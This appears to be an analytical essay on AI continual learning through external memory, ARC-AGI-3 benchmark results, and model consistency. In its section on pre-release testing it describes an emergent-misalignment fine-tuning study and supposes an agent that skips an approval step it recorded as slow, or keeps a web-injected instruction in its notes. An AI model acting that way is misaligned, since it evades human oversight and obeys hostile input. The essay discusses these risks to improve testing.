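A system can keep learning while its weights stay the same, as long as the text it works from improves. A model's answer can be written as f(θ, c), where θ is its weights and c is its context. Retraining changes θ, while a system with external memory changes only c, by recording past work and adding the useful parts to the context later. Because the weights don't change, catastrophic forgetting doesn't arise, but the system can still lose a note or fail to find it.

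### How the system carries a lesson forward

An agent that does a firm's bookkeeping has the whole history of its current session in its context window, including the invoices, its own reasoning and the accountant's comments. If it enters a Canadian supplier's bill in US dollars and the accountant corrects it, it will probably get that supplier's next bill right.

It does so through attention. For each new token, the network compares a list of numbers q with a list k for every earlier token. Leaving out a scaling factor, earlier token i then gets the share

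exp(q·kᵢ) / Σ exp(q·kⱼ),

and the network mixes the contents of the earlier tokens in those proportions. If three earlier tokens score 4, 1 and 0, the first gets 94% of the weight. When the supplier's name comes up again, the correction scores highly and affects the answer. The price is that every token has to be compared with every earlier one, about n²/2 comparisons for n tokens, so a history ten times as long needs a hundred times as many.

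The agent can carry the lesson into another session by writing it to a file. It might save a fact ("this supplier bills in Canadian dollars") or a skill file, which holds instructions for a whole procedure such as closing the month's accounts, perhaps with a program that does part of the work. In a later session, the agent can look through an index of its files or search them for keywords. Some systems also turn each note into a list of numbers, do the same for the current request, and fetch the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's. Retrieval can fail without anyone noticing, because an agent that doesn't find the note simply repeats the old mistake.

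Long sessions also need a way to free up space in the context window. The crudest method is truncation, which drops the oldest material. In compaction, the model writes a summary of the session and continues from that, but every summary leaves something out. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten and a 36% chance of surviving twenty.

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its models write private reasoning before they reply or use a tool. ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex keep that reasoning in the conversation history and summarise the history when it grows too long. OpenAI also trains its models under these conditions, so their weights, which stay fixed during use, have already adapted to this kind of memory.

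Google released a feature called Personal Intelligence in January 2026. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that it was "the first baby steps" towards an assistant that understands its user. He wanted more than the user's data in the context window, and said the ideal was something that "actually changes the model over time". He also wanted systems to "just store the important things", as he said the brain does.

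Notes and compaction are already meant to keep only the important information, so Hassabis's complaint applies most strongly to a system that relies on a huge context window alone. To extend it to a system that takes notes, he would have to argue that models are bad at selecting what to keep, or that text can't hold the information they need.

### Patel's case against notes

Dwarkesh Patel made the second argument in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help him write. These tasks are short and involve only text, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten. He was more bothered that they did not improve however often he rewrote their instructions, while his human editors kept getting better.

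He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and leaving written advice for the next one. No student could play Charlie Parker from the advice, however good it became.

The comparison is fair for a skill the learner lacks altogether. But a language model is more like a session musician who can already play in many styles and has to find out which one the client wants. Written advice can help that musician a lot. Patel's own experience supports this. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph became good. The model had learned his taste within the session, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

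He didn't think summaries would solve the problem outside software engineering, and he had seen them fail even there. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the change. Better models could reduce such failures by choosing better what to include, but cases where the worker couldn't state the reason at all are harder.

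Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected a laboratory to release something called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. By February 2026, his rating of the models at choosing clips had risen to about seven. They had improved at his work without learning on the job, but his complaint was always about how they improve with practice, rather than how well they perform at the start.

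Two people replied beneath the June essay. One, who helped write "AI 2027", agrees with most of it but gives even odds of flexible continual learning by the end of 2028, because AI that can do research should by then have sped up the search for a method. The other disputes that people learn in a fundamentally different way, arguing that they mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which reinforcement learning could imitate. On this view, the difference is one of degree, because models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt. The second commenter also suspects that building on in-context learning may work better, and notes that coding agents at the time were failing for simpler reasons than a lack of experience. That point was strong in 2025, but it weakens as agents improve, because inexperience then causes a larger share of the remaining failures.

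### ARC-AGI-3: learning a game without instructions

Experimenters can test the claim that models learn little from each attempt. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released a benchmark that measures how quickly an agent learns an unfamiliar game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to work as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned, so a model with fixed weights has to use its context to improve during the game.

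The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. They also tried to exclude luck by rejecting levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The 110 private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI earns (h/a)² for that level. The credit for using fewer actions than the person is capped. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25%. Testers stop the AI at five times the human count, when finishing the level would earn 4%. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last is worth a third of the total.

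Members of the public set the human baseline at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 people took part and calls the benchmark "100% solvable by humans". This means that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each game on their first attempt, not that a typical person can finish them all. On the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) were successful, and only two of fourteen people finished the game bp35. OpenAI later used the logs to estimate that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

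When the benchmark came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. This looked like strong evidence for Patel's view, since ordinary people could learn these games in minutes.

### How much of the gap was memory

Much of the problem came from the harness, the software that supplies a model's context, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize had used a very simple harness because it wanted to measure the model itself, and its early tests supported that choice. In those tests, a harness that researchers had built using a few of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, because the strategy they had supplied didn't transfer.

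In July, OpenAI found a more general problem in the harness used to test its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had scored 7.8% on private games, though it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest material once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is only about forty frames of 4,096 cells each.

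OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, as it does in its products. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. Chollet accepted the change, telling The Decoder that it was fair to use general settings open to all customers, but not harnesses made for the benchmark (*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

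ARC Prize now reports two kinds of score, one from a standard harness and one from the provider's adapter. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. The table gives results on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

| Model | Own notes only | Provider's memory settings | Source |
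|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | Faisal; ARC Prize |

The GPT-6 figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Most of the others come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the foundation's December results. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the higher Fable 5.2 score without naming the setup, but the score presumably comes from Anthropic's own settings.

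GPT-6 Astra's score depended much more on memory than on reasoning effort. It scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort with only its own notes. I think the gap is partly due to the model choosing badly what to write down, which would support Hassabis. But OpenAI's models also train with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness is unfamiliar to them as well as harder.

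The result is also evidence against part of the claim that models learn slowly from experience. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

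Astra learned each game by writing a compact description of it in a shorthand it made up for that game. Its notes covered where the objects were, how they affected each other and which moves remained. The 99.9% run was still expensive, at about $18,800 for 55 games, or $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each win.

Training on similar games may account for some of the progress between March and September. The foundation suspects this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning without being told about it. ARC-AGI-3's private games make this harder but don't rule it out, since a developer could generate thousands of similar games.

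Smaller models have made much less progress. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on the static puzzles of the older ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Learning by acting seems to be a different ability from learning from a few examples, and so far only the strongest models have much of it.

Even a perfect score covers only a short period of learning. People can finish each game in about twenty minutes, its rules never change, and nothing the player learns in one game has to carry over to the next. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as AGI. Its next benchmark is planned for early 2027 and, according to Faisal, will test the invention of new ideas. It may therefore not test learning over months, which is Patel's concern.

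### New rules from long documents

*CL-bench* (2026) tests whether a model can learn something new from a text and use it. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, and each context contains the new knowledge its tasks require. In some tasks, the model must reason in an unfamiliar field or apply a made-up system of rules. In others, it must follow a procedure or find a pattern in data. Graders use 31,607 specific criteria, about seventeen per task.

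In February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. The models had everything they needed in their context, so they failed at learning from it rather than at retrieval. This is evidence against the idea that a long context window is enough if it contains the right documents. But GPT-5.1 is now several generations old, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in about eight months, so the 23.7% figure is a poor guide to models in December.

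*From Context to Skills* (2026) presents a method meant to improve these scores without changing the weights. A model practises on each context in five rounds of self-play, with five tasks per round, and extracts skills to use on the real tasks. The computation needed for learning happens before the work begins, which makes sense for a document that a company will use many times.

### Remembering a fact and getting better at a job

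Facts are the easy case for external memory. The supplier's currency fits in one line, and an agent that finds that line needs nothing else. Shenfeld and colleagues' test with articles on recent disasters also suggested that external memory works well for facts.

Some skills also work well as text, particularly those that a program can carry out. In one test, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code while it played. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat, for moving patrols and finally for checking its predictions against what happened. Such programs last, so the model doesn't have to relearn what they do, and another copy of the model can use them at once. Patel expected continual learning to become powerful when copies could pool what they had learned in different jobs, and shared files already allow a modest version of this.

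Other developers have used the same approach with weaker models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against the record of play and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games with unchanged weights. The researchers reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better result, which people in the human study couldn't do. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the two figures come from different sets of games. These comparisons therefore overstate the gain, though the differences in testing probably don't explain all of it.

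Programs and written rules suit games, accounts and software because rules in those areas are either right or wrong. Patel's clips are harder to handle this way because editors have put little of their sense of an audience into words. A model can store examples of good and bad clips and imitate the pattern, as it did with Patel's paragraphs. No one knows whether a thousand such examples in a file would equal six months of practice, and the answer probably differs between jobs.

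An experimenter could test fairly directly whether an agent learns from its notes by giving two copies the same hundred jobs in the same order, letting the first keep its notes and wiping the second's after each job. If the first copy succeeds on 60% of the early jobs and 80% of the late ones while the second stays at 60%, the notes have produced a 20-percentage-point improvement. Testing both copies on a new kind of job would then help show whether the first had gained skill or only stored old answers. ARC-AGI-3 does something similar within one game, but each game is much too short for a person to become experienced.

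### What a test before release covers

Developers test a model's capabilities and behavior before releasing it. In the notation above, those tests sample f(θ, c) for one set of weights and a limited range of contexts. Continued learning takes the system outside that sample, whether it changes the weights or the context.

New weights make the problem obvious, because the company is then running a model that nobody has tested. Even a narrow update can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. Testing only the model's programming would have missed this change. The effect disappeared when the training requests explained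 that the flawed code was for a computer security class.

This matters for the schedule that the "AI 2027" author described under Patel's essay, in which developers fine-tune the model again every week and eventually every day, partly on data from real work. If a full evaluation takes two weeks, a model that changes weekly will always be at least one version newer than the last one fully tested. Amodei's suggestion that leaving out continual learning might help keep AI safe makes most sense as a response to this problem.

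Fixed weights are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because a system's abilities can depend heavily on its memory. On the same ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different memory setup. A developer who tests a model for a dangerous ability with a harness that discards its reasoning could conclude that the ability is missing, even though customers can get it by turning on two settings. Tests before release should therefore use the best memory setup available, including those that outsiders build.

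Accumulated notes can also change what a system tends to do. An agent might record that an approval step slows the work, and later skip that step. An instruction hidden in a web page could end up in an agent's notes and still affect its work a month later. Such changes in behavior don't require changing the weights, and they wouldn't show up in a test that starts with an empty memory.

Notes have an advantage over new weights because people can read and delete them. But the setup with the highest scores gives up part of this advantage, because it preserves reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't see. Astra's shorthand was dense but readable. One reply to Patel warns that a memory made of the network's internal numbers instead of words, sometimes called neuralese, would greatly increase the risk of a model with aims its developers didn't intend.

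The obvious remedy is to retest the system as it learns. *RADE* recommends regression tests for new weights, and a company could extend these to memory. It would run a fixed set of tests on the model with an empty memory and again with its accumulated memory, then investigate any difference in the results.

It couldn't do this thoroughly for every customer. Testing each of a million separate memories once would cost about $19 billion at the price of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 run. Sampling is much cheaper. If a harmful change has affected 1% of the memories, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the change has affected only one memory in 10,000, the same chance requires a sample of about 30,000. The tests also have to trigger the bad behaviour, which is difficult when it depends on something in one customer's private notes.

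## Consistency: why systems that solve hard problems fail easy ones

Inconsistency can limit the value of testing a system before release, because the system may later handle the same work differently. Hassabis's term "consistency" covers three separate problems. A system may be far better at some subjects than at others. It may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. It may also succeed at a task once and fail when given exactly the same task again.

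Hassabis's example of systems that win Olympiad gold but make elementary mistakes mainly illustrates sensitivity to wording. The Tribune quotes him as saying the mistakes appear when someone poses the question "in a certain way", and he added the same condition the day before, according to the Indian Institute of Science transcript. The example also shows uneven ability, though within mathematics rather than across subjects, and it doesn't involve repeated runs.

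You can't tell from a single wrong answer which problem a system has. Suppose it gets a simple sum wrong, and an experimenter asks it 20 more times in the original wording and 20 times in a plainer one. If it is right 3 times in the original wording and 20 times in the plainer one, the wording caused the mistake. If it is right 12 times in the original wording and 13 times in the plainer one, the mistake was largely chance. If it is wrong all 40 times, it probably can't do that kind of sum.

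### Hard proofs and reworded questions

Systems have become even better at the hard problems in Hassabis's example. The Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each and requires full proofs. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 in 2025, enough for gold. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored 42 in July 2026. It was the lightest of the three models in its family.

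Huawei announced a perfect score too, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and RedNote said it submitted its answers to the organisers for marking. Seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores. In an unofficial run, an investor at Menlo Ventures gave the problems to four other AI systems and reported 42 points for each.

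A perfect score on six problems is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would still get full marks 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

The best-known evidence that AI systems fail easy problems comes from models that are now outdated. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned school word problems from a popular benchmark into templates, so that researchers could change the names and numbers without changing the reasoning. The models of the time scored lower when only the numbers changed. Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered some scores by up to 65%. In one problem about picking kiwis, the added remark was that five of the fruit were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five.

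Later models cope much better with at least one kind of surface change. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models 360 newly written planning problems and checked every solution with a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. The researchers then replaced the meaningful names with meaningless ones. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, which treats names as arbitrary labels. Gemini's score fell but remained competitive with the best planners, so the model uses the meanings of words but can still plan well without them.

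AI models still have trouble with everyday requests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents on two benchmarks. The models were released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, working with files and several steps of reasoning, while τ-bench simulates airline customer service.

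The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each request five times as a hurried person might type it, keeping the information the same but adding typos and abbreviations and leaving out words. A formal question about a capital city became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" They measured robustness by dividing accuracy on the reworded requests by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% therefore scores 0.85.

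Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's booking tools allow only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading does limited harm. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search, and later steps make the error worse. Oddly, the models handled simulated technical faults, such as tool timeouts, better than casual typing.

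The ratio can also miss changes that cancel out. A model might solve 80 of 100 original requests, then, after rewording, fail 20 of those and solve the 20 it had failed before. It would score a perfect 1, although 40 of its results had changed. The study therefore supports Hassabis's complaint for models up to spring 2026, at least on open-ended tasks, and may understate the inconsistency. It doesn't show how often those models get reworded school sums wrong.

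### Profiles of ability

Unevenness across subjects needs a different measure. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proposed giving each model a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. Their paper is dated three weeks before Hassabis spoke in New Delhi.

The most detailed published profile is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing which mental abilities tend to go together in people's test results. Each ability is worth 10 points.

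| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 overall, but its scores are just as uneven, with full marks in two areas and zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would still have a disabling form of amnesia. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the areas equally, because a system could earn nine points for speed while remembering nothing between sessions.

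*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as being adequate in every domain, and varies an exponent p in the formula that combines the scores. The standard formula of this kind, for ten scores x between 0 and 1, is

[(x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ)/10]^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = ½ it gets 49%, because low scores count for more. As p approaches zero, so does GPT-5's result, because in the limit a single score of zero makes the whole result zero. That standard is harsh, but it is close to Hassabis's definition, in which strengths don't make up for weaknesses.

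A profile like this would miss Hassabis's example. It gives GPT-5 full marks in mathematics, and Reynolds points out that the framework tests each system only once, so it would not reveal failures caused by awkward wording or bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues do recommend rephrasing questions, but mainly to catch models that were trained on the test.

A model's strengths can also hide its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "capability contortions". For example, a long context window substitutes for lasting memory, and web search compensates for a model's tendency to invent facts (GPT-5 earned none of the four available points for avoiding this). Users may not notice the weakness until the substitute fails.

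The website for the Center for AI Safety's *A Definition of AGI* lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The profile is therefore several generations out of date, and its low scores for reasoning and vision are probably the least reliable guide to models in December 2026.

### Why an average hides unreliability

Suppose two systems each score 90% on a benchmark. System A has a 90% chance of solving each task on any given attempt. System B always solves the same nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. If someone runs each task eight times, their results look very different.

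| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved in all eight runs | 43% | 90% |
| Tasks solved at least once | over 99.99% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The 43% is 0.9⁸, the chance of succeeding in all eight independent runs at 90% per run. Pass^k is the share of tasks that a system solves in all k runs, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once. A benchmark that reports only pass@k makes System A look almost perfect.

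Which system is more useful depends on whether anyone can check the work. A programmer with a good set of tests should prefer A, because they can just run it again when an attempt fails. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds should usually prefer B, because its staff can learn which requests not to give it.

Rabanser and colleagues use a measure called outcome consistency. If p is the system's success rate on one task over several runs, its score for that task is (2p − 1)², and the overall score is the average over all tasks. The score is 1 when the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. A system that fails at everything therefore scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. The score also tends to be too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it would average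 0.2, because the share of successes in a small sample often differs from one half by chance.

Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and found low outcome consistency in all 15 models. An earlier preprint miscalculated this score, so older quotations of it may be wrong. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, calls the gap between pass@k and pass^k substantial. Accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of releases, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and self-assessment rose only slightly. The combined score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

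Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The researchers suspect that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their choice of approach varies more between runs.

The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, so a single task moves the accuracy by almost four percentage points. It also ran each benchmark with only one harness. For OpenAI's models, the researchers used an older interface that doesn't carry private reasoning from one step to the next. Discarding that reasoning badly hurt GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on ARC-AGI-3, so the study may understate how reliable OpenAI's models are in normal use.

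### Whether errors become more random on longer tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is random. They split it into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

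If the correct answer to a question is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that alternates between 7 and 13 also has an average squared error of 9, but its answers average 10, so all of the error comes from variance. A model that alternates between 11 and 15 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so variance makes up 4/13 of its error, an error-incoherence of 31%.

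The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on questions about science, general knowledge, software repair and AI safety, collecting at least 30 answers to most questions. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on probabilities. In every setting, the random share of the error was larger on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

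Longer questions are usually harder, which might explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared answers to the same question, splitting them into those with more and less reasoning than the median. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer answers were much more random. Yet when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the random share of errors fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Length itself is therefore probably not the cause, and a model may instead write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

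Larger Qwen3 models made fewer systematic and random errors. The random share of their errors shrank on easy questions but stayed level or grew on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. A growing random share doesn't mean that the model became less reliable. If systematic error (bias²) falls from 20 to 2 while random error (variance) falls from 20 to 8, the random share rises from 50% to 80% even though the model's answers vary less.

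Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited to models from 2025 and tasks with clear correct answers, and they expect bias to dominate where developers have trained a model towards a badly specified goal. Their finding still matters for long projects, where small errors can accumulate from one step to the next.

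### Where the unevenness comes from

Training data explains much of the unevenness between subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that models do best in subjects with vast amounts of data, such as general knowledge, writing and mathematics. Pretraining also minimises the average prediction error across all tokens, so rare material has little influence. If one token in 100,000 comes from an unusual type of question, lowering the error on those tokens by 1 lowers the average by only 0.00001.

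Training data may also explain the error on the kiwi problem. School math problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need, so a model trained on thousands of them can do well by using every number, but this approach fails when a problem includes an irrelevant one.

Reinforcement learning adds to the unevenness because developers can most easily reward a model when a program can check its answer. This favours contest mathematics and code over tasks such as noticing that a customer has asked an ambiguous question. Reinforcement learning also does little to remove rare mistakes. In a common form of the method, the model learns from differences in score between several attempts at the same question. If it gets an easy question right 99% of the time, eight attempts will all succeed 92% of the time, and the model will then learn nothing from them. The model learns much more from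 hard problems, where some attempts succeed and others fail.

Some elementary mistakes come from tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a model receives. "Strawberry" may arrive as two or three tokens instead of ten letters, so to count the r's, the model has to have learned how each token is spelled. Decimals can cause similar trouble. *A Definition of AGI* includes a test question on whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger. If the digits after the point reach the model as "11" and "9", 5.11 can look larger, and in software version numbers 5.11 does come after 5.9. Writing 5.9 as 5.90 would make the comparison easier, so even a trivial change of wording can affect the answer.

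Runs with the same prompt and settings differ largely because of random sampling. A model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software picks one at random with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being picked at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

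Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, but repeated runs still differed. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each step rounds down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A busy server groups users' requests in batches of different sizes, which can change the order of addition. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different token.

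### Checking, voting and wider training

The simplest remedy is to have the model check its answer. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and its check rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Then 97.7% of the answers that pass are right. If the check is no better than guessing, the figure stays at 90%.

A model therefore needs to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, and estimating its overall accuracy is not enough. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to recheck.

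Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones. But on GAIA they were no better at identifying their own failures, and some of the newest were worse. On τ-bench, discarding low-confidence answers helped most models no more than discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. Hassabis wants models that know how confident to be in a whole statement, and these results show that this is a real weakness. When an outside check is available, such as running a program's tests, using it avoids the problem.

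Voting doesn't require a system to recognize its own errors. The system answers the same question several times and returns the most common answer. If each answer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five is right 99.1% of the time. But on a question with two possible answers where the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time. Voting makes the model more consistent in both cases, but in the second it also makes the model wrong more often.

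Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, so averaging four answers left about a quarter of it, while bias did not change. Asking the question in several wordings and voting across the answers might also turn some errors caused by wording into variance, which averaging can reduce.

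Voting takes several times as much computation, and it suits answers better than actions, because an agent can't issue five refunds and keep only the most common one. The agent could vote on a plan before acting, but it may then have to make a new decision based on the result.

Developers can address the cause of inconsistency by training on many wordings of each request and on more kinds of task, but they can't cover everything. If a request has ten details and a user might phrase each in three ways, it has 59,049 versions (3¹⁰). The model therefore has to learn to ignore differences that don't matter. Amodei expects broader reinforcement learning to produce this kind of generalisation, but LeCun doubts it will.

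In the Princeton study, calibration and compliance with rules improved much more than consistency did, which Rabanser and colleagues take as a sign that developers had deliberately trained for the first two. Consistency might also improve if developers trained for it. They would have to reward it together with accuracy, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

### Human ability is uneven too

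People also have jagged abilities. A brilliant mathematician may be unable to cook or find the way home. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a score of 100% on their test describes someone who has mastered every area it covers, rather than anyone with a college degree. Many educated adults would presumably score lower.

*The Hot Mess of AI* includes a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how coherently they behave. The ones that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. These are only impressions, though, and having many conflicting aims is different from being unable to do easy sums.

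The objection is strong against a demand for perfectly even abilities, but less so against Hassabis's actual complaint. Human abilities tend to be correlated, which led psychologists to speak of general intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* notes that an extreme deficit in one area usually impairs a person's life as a whole. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but had no long-term memory storage, a profile that would suggest brain damage in a person.

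Human unevenness is also easier to predict. An employer knows that a good accountant may be a poor public speaker, but doesn't worry that the accountant will add up a column wrongly if the request is impolite. Users don't yet have such reliable expectations of AI systems. It is hard to compare people with AI on repeated runs because people remember the task from their first attempt, so nobody can say exactly how much steadier people are by the measure that Rabanser and colleagues use.

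### What has changed since February 2026

Unevenness has shrunk on several of the tests that showed it most clearly, and much of what remains seems to have moved to longer, more open-ended work. According to Dupple's *Super Human AI in 2026* (2026), in May GPT-5.5 scored 85% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the human baseline was 60%, while leading models still scored below 1% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. By autumn, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved those games.

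Astra did much worse without OpenAI's memory settings, so some of the unevenness comes from the software around a model. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd warns against attributing all of it to that software, because some gaps look like missing skills.

There is less evidence that models have become more consistent across rewordings and repeated runs. The newest model in the Princeton study came out in May, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Up to then, reliability had improved moderately on the structured airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA's open-ended questions. The autumn models may well be more consistent, but higher scores on hard benchmarks don't show that, because accuracy had been rising for two years without much effect on consistency.

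Failures also appear to be moving to harder tasks partly because researchers retire a benchmark once models do well on it and design a new one around what models still can't do. Few people go back to check whether frontier models still make mistakes in school arithmetic.

Hassabis's example would be easy to test. An experimenter could write each of 200 elementary questions in ten ways, then ask a model from February and one from December each version ten times. The 20,000 short answers from each model would be cheap at current prices. If the December model still failed on particular wordings, Hassabis's complaint would hold even for a model that gets full marks at the Olympiad.

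## Long-term planning: from hours to years

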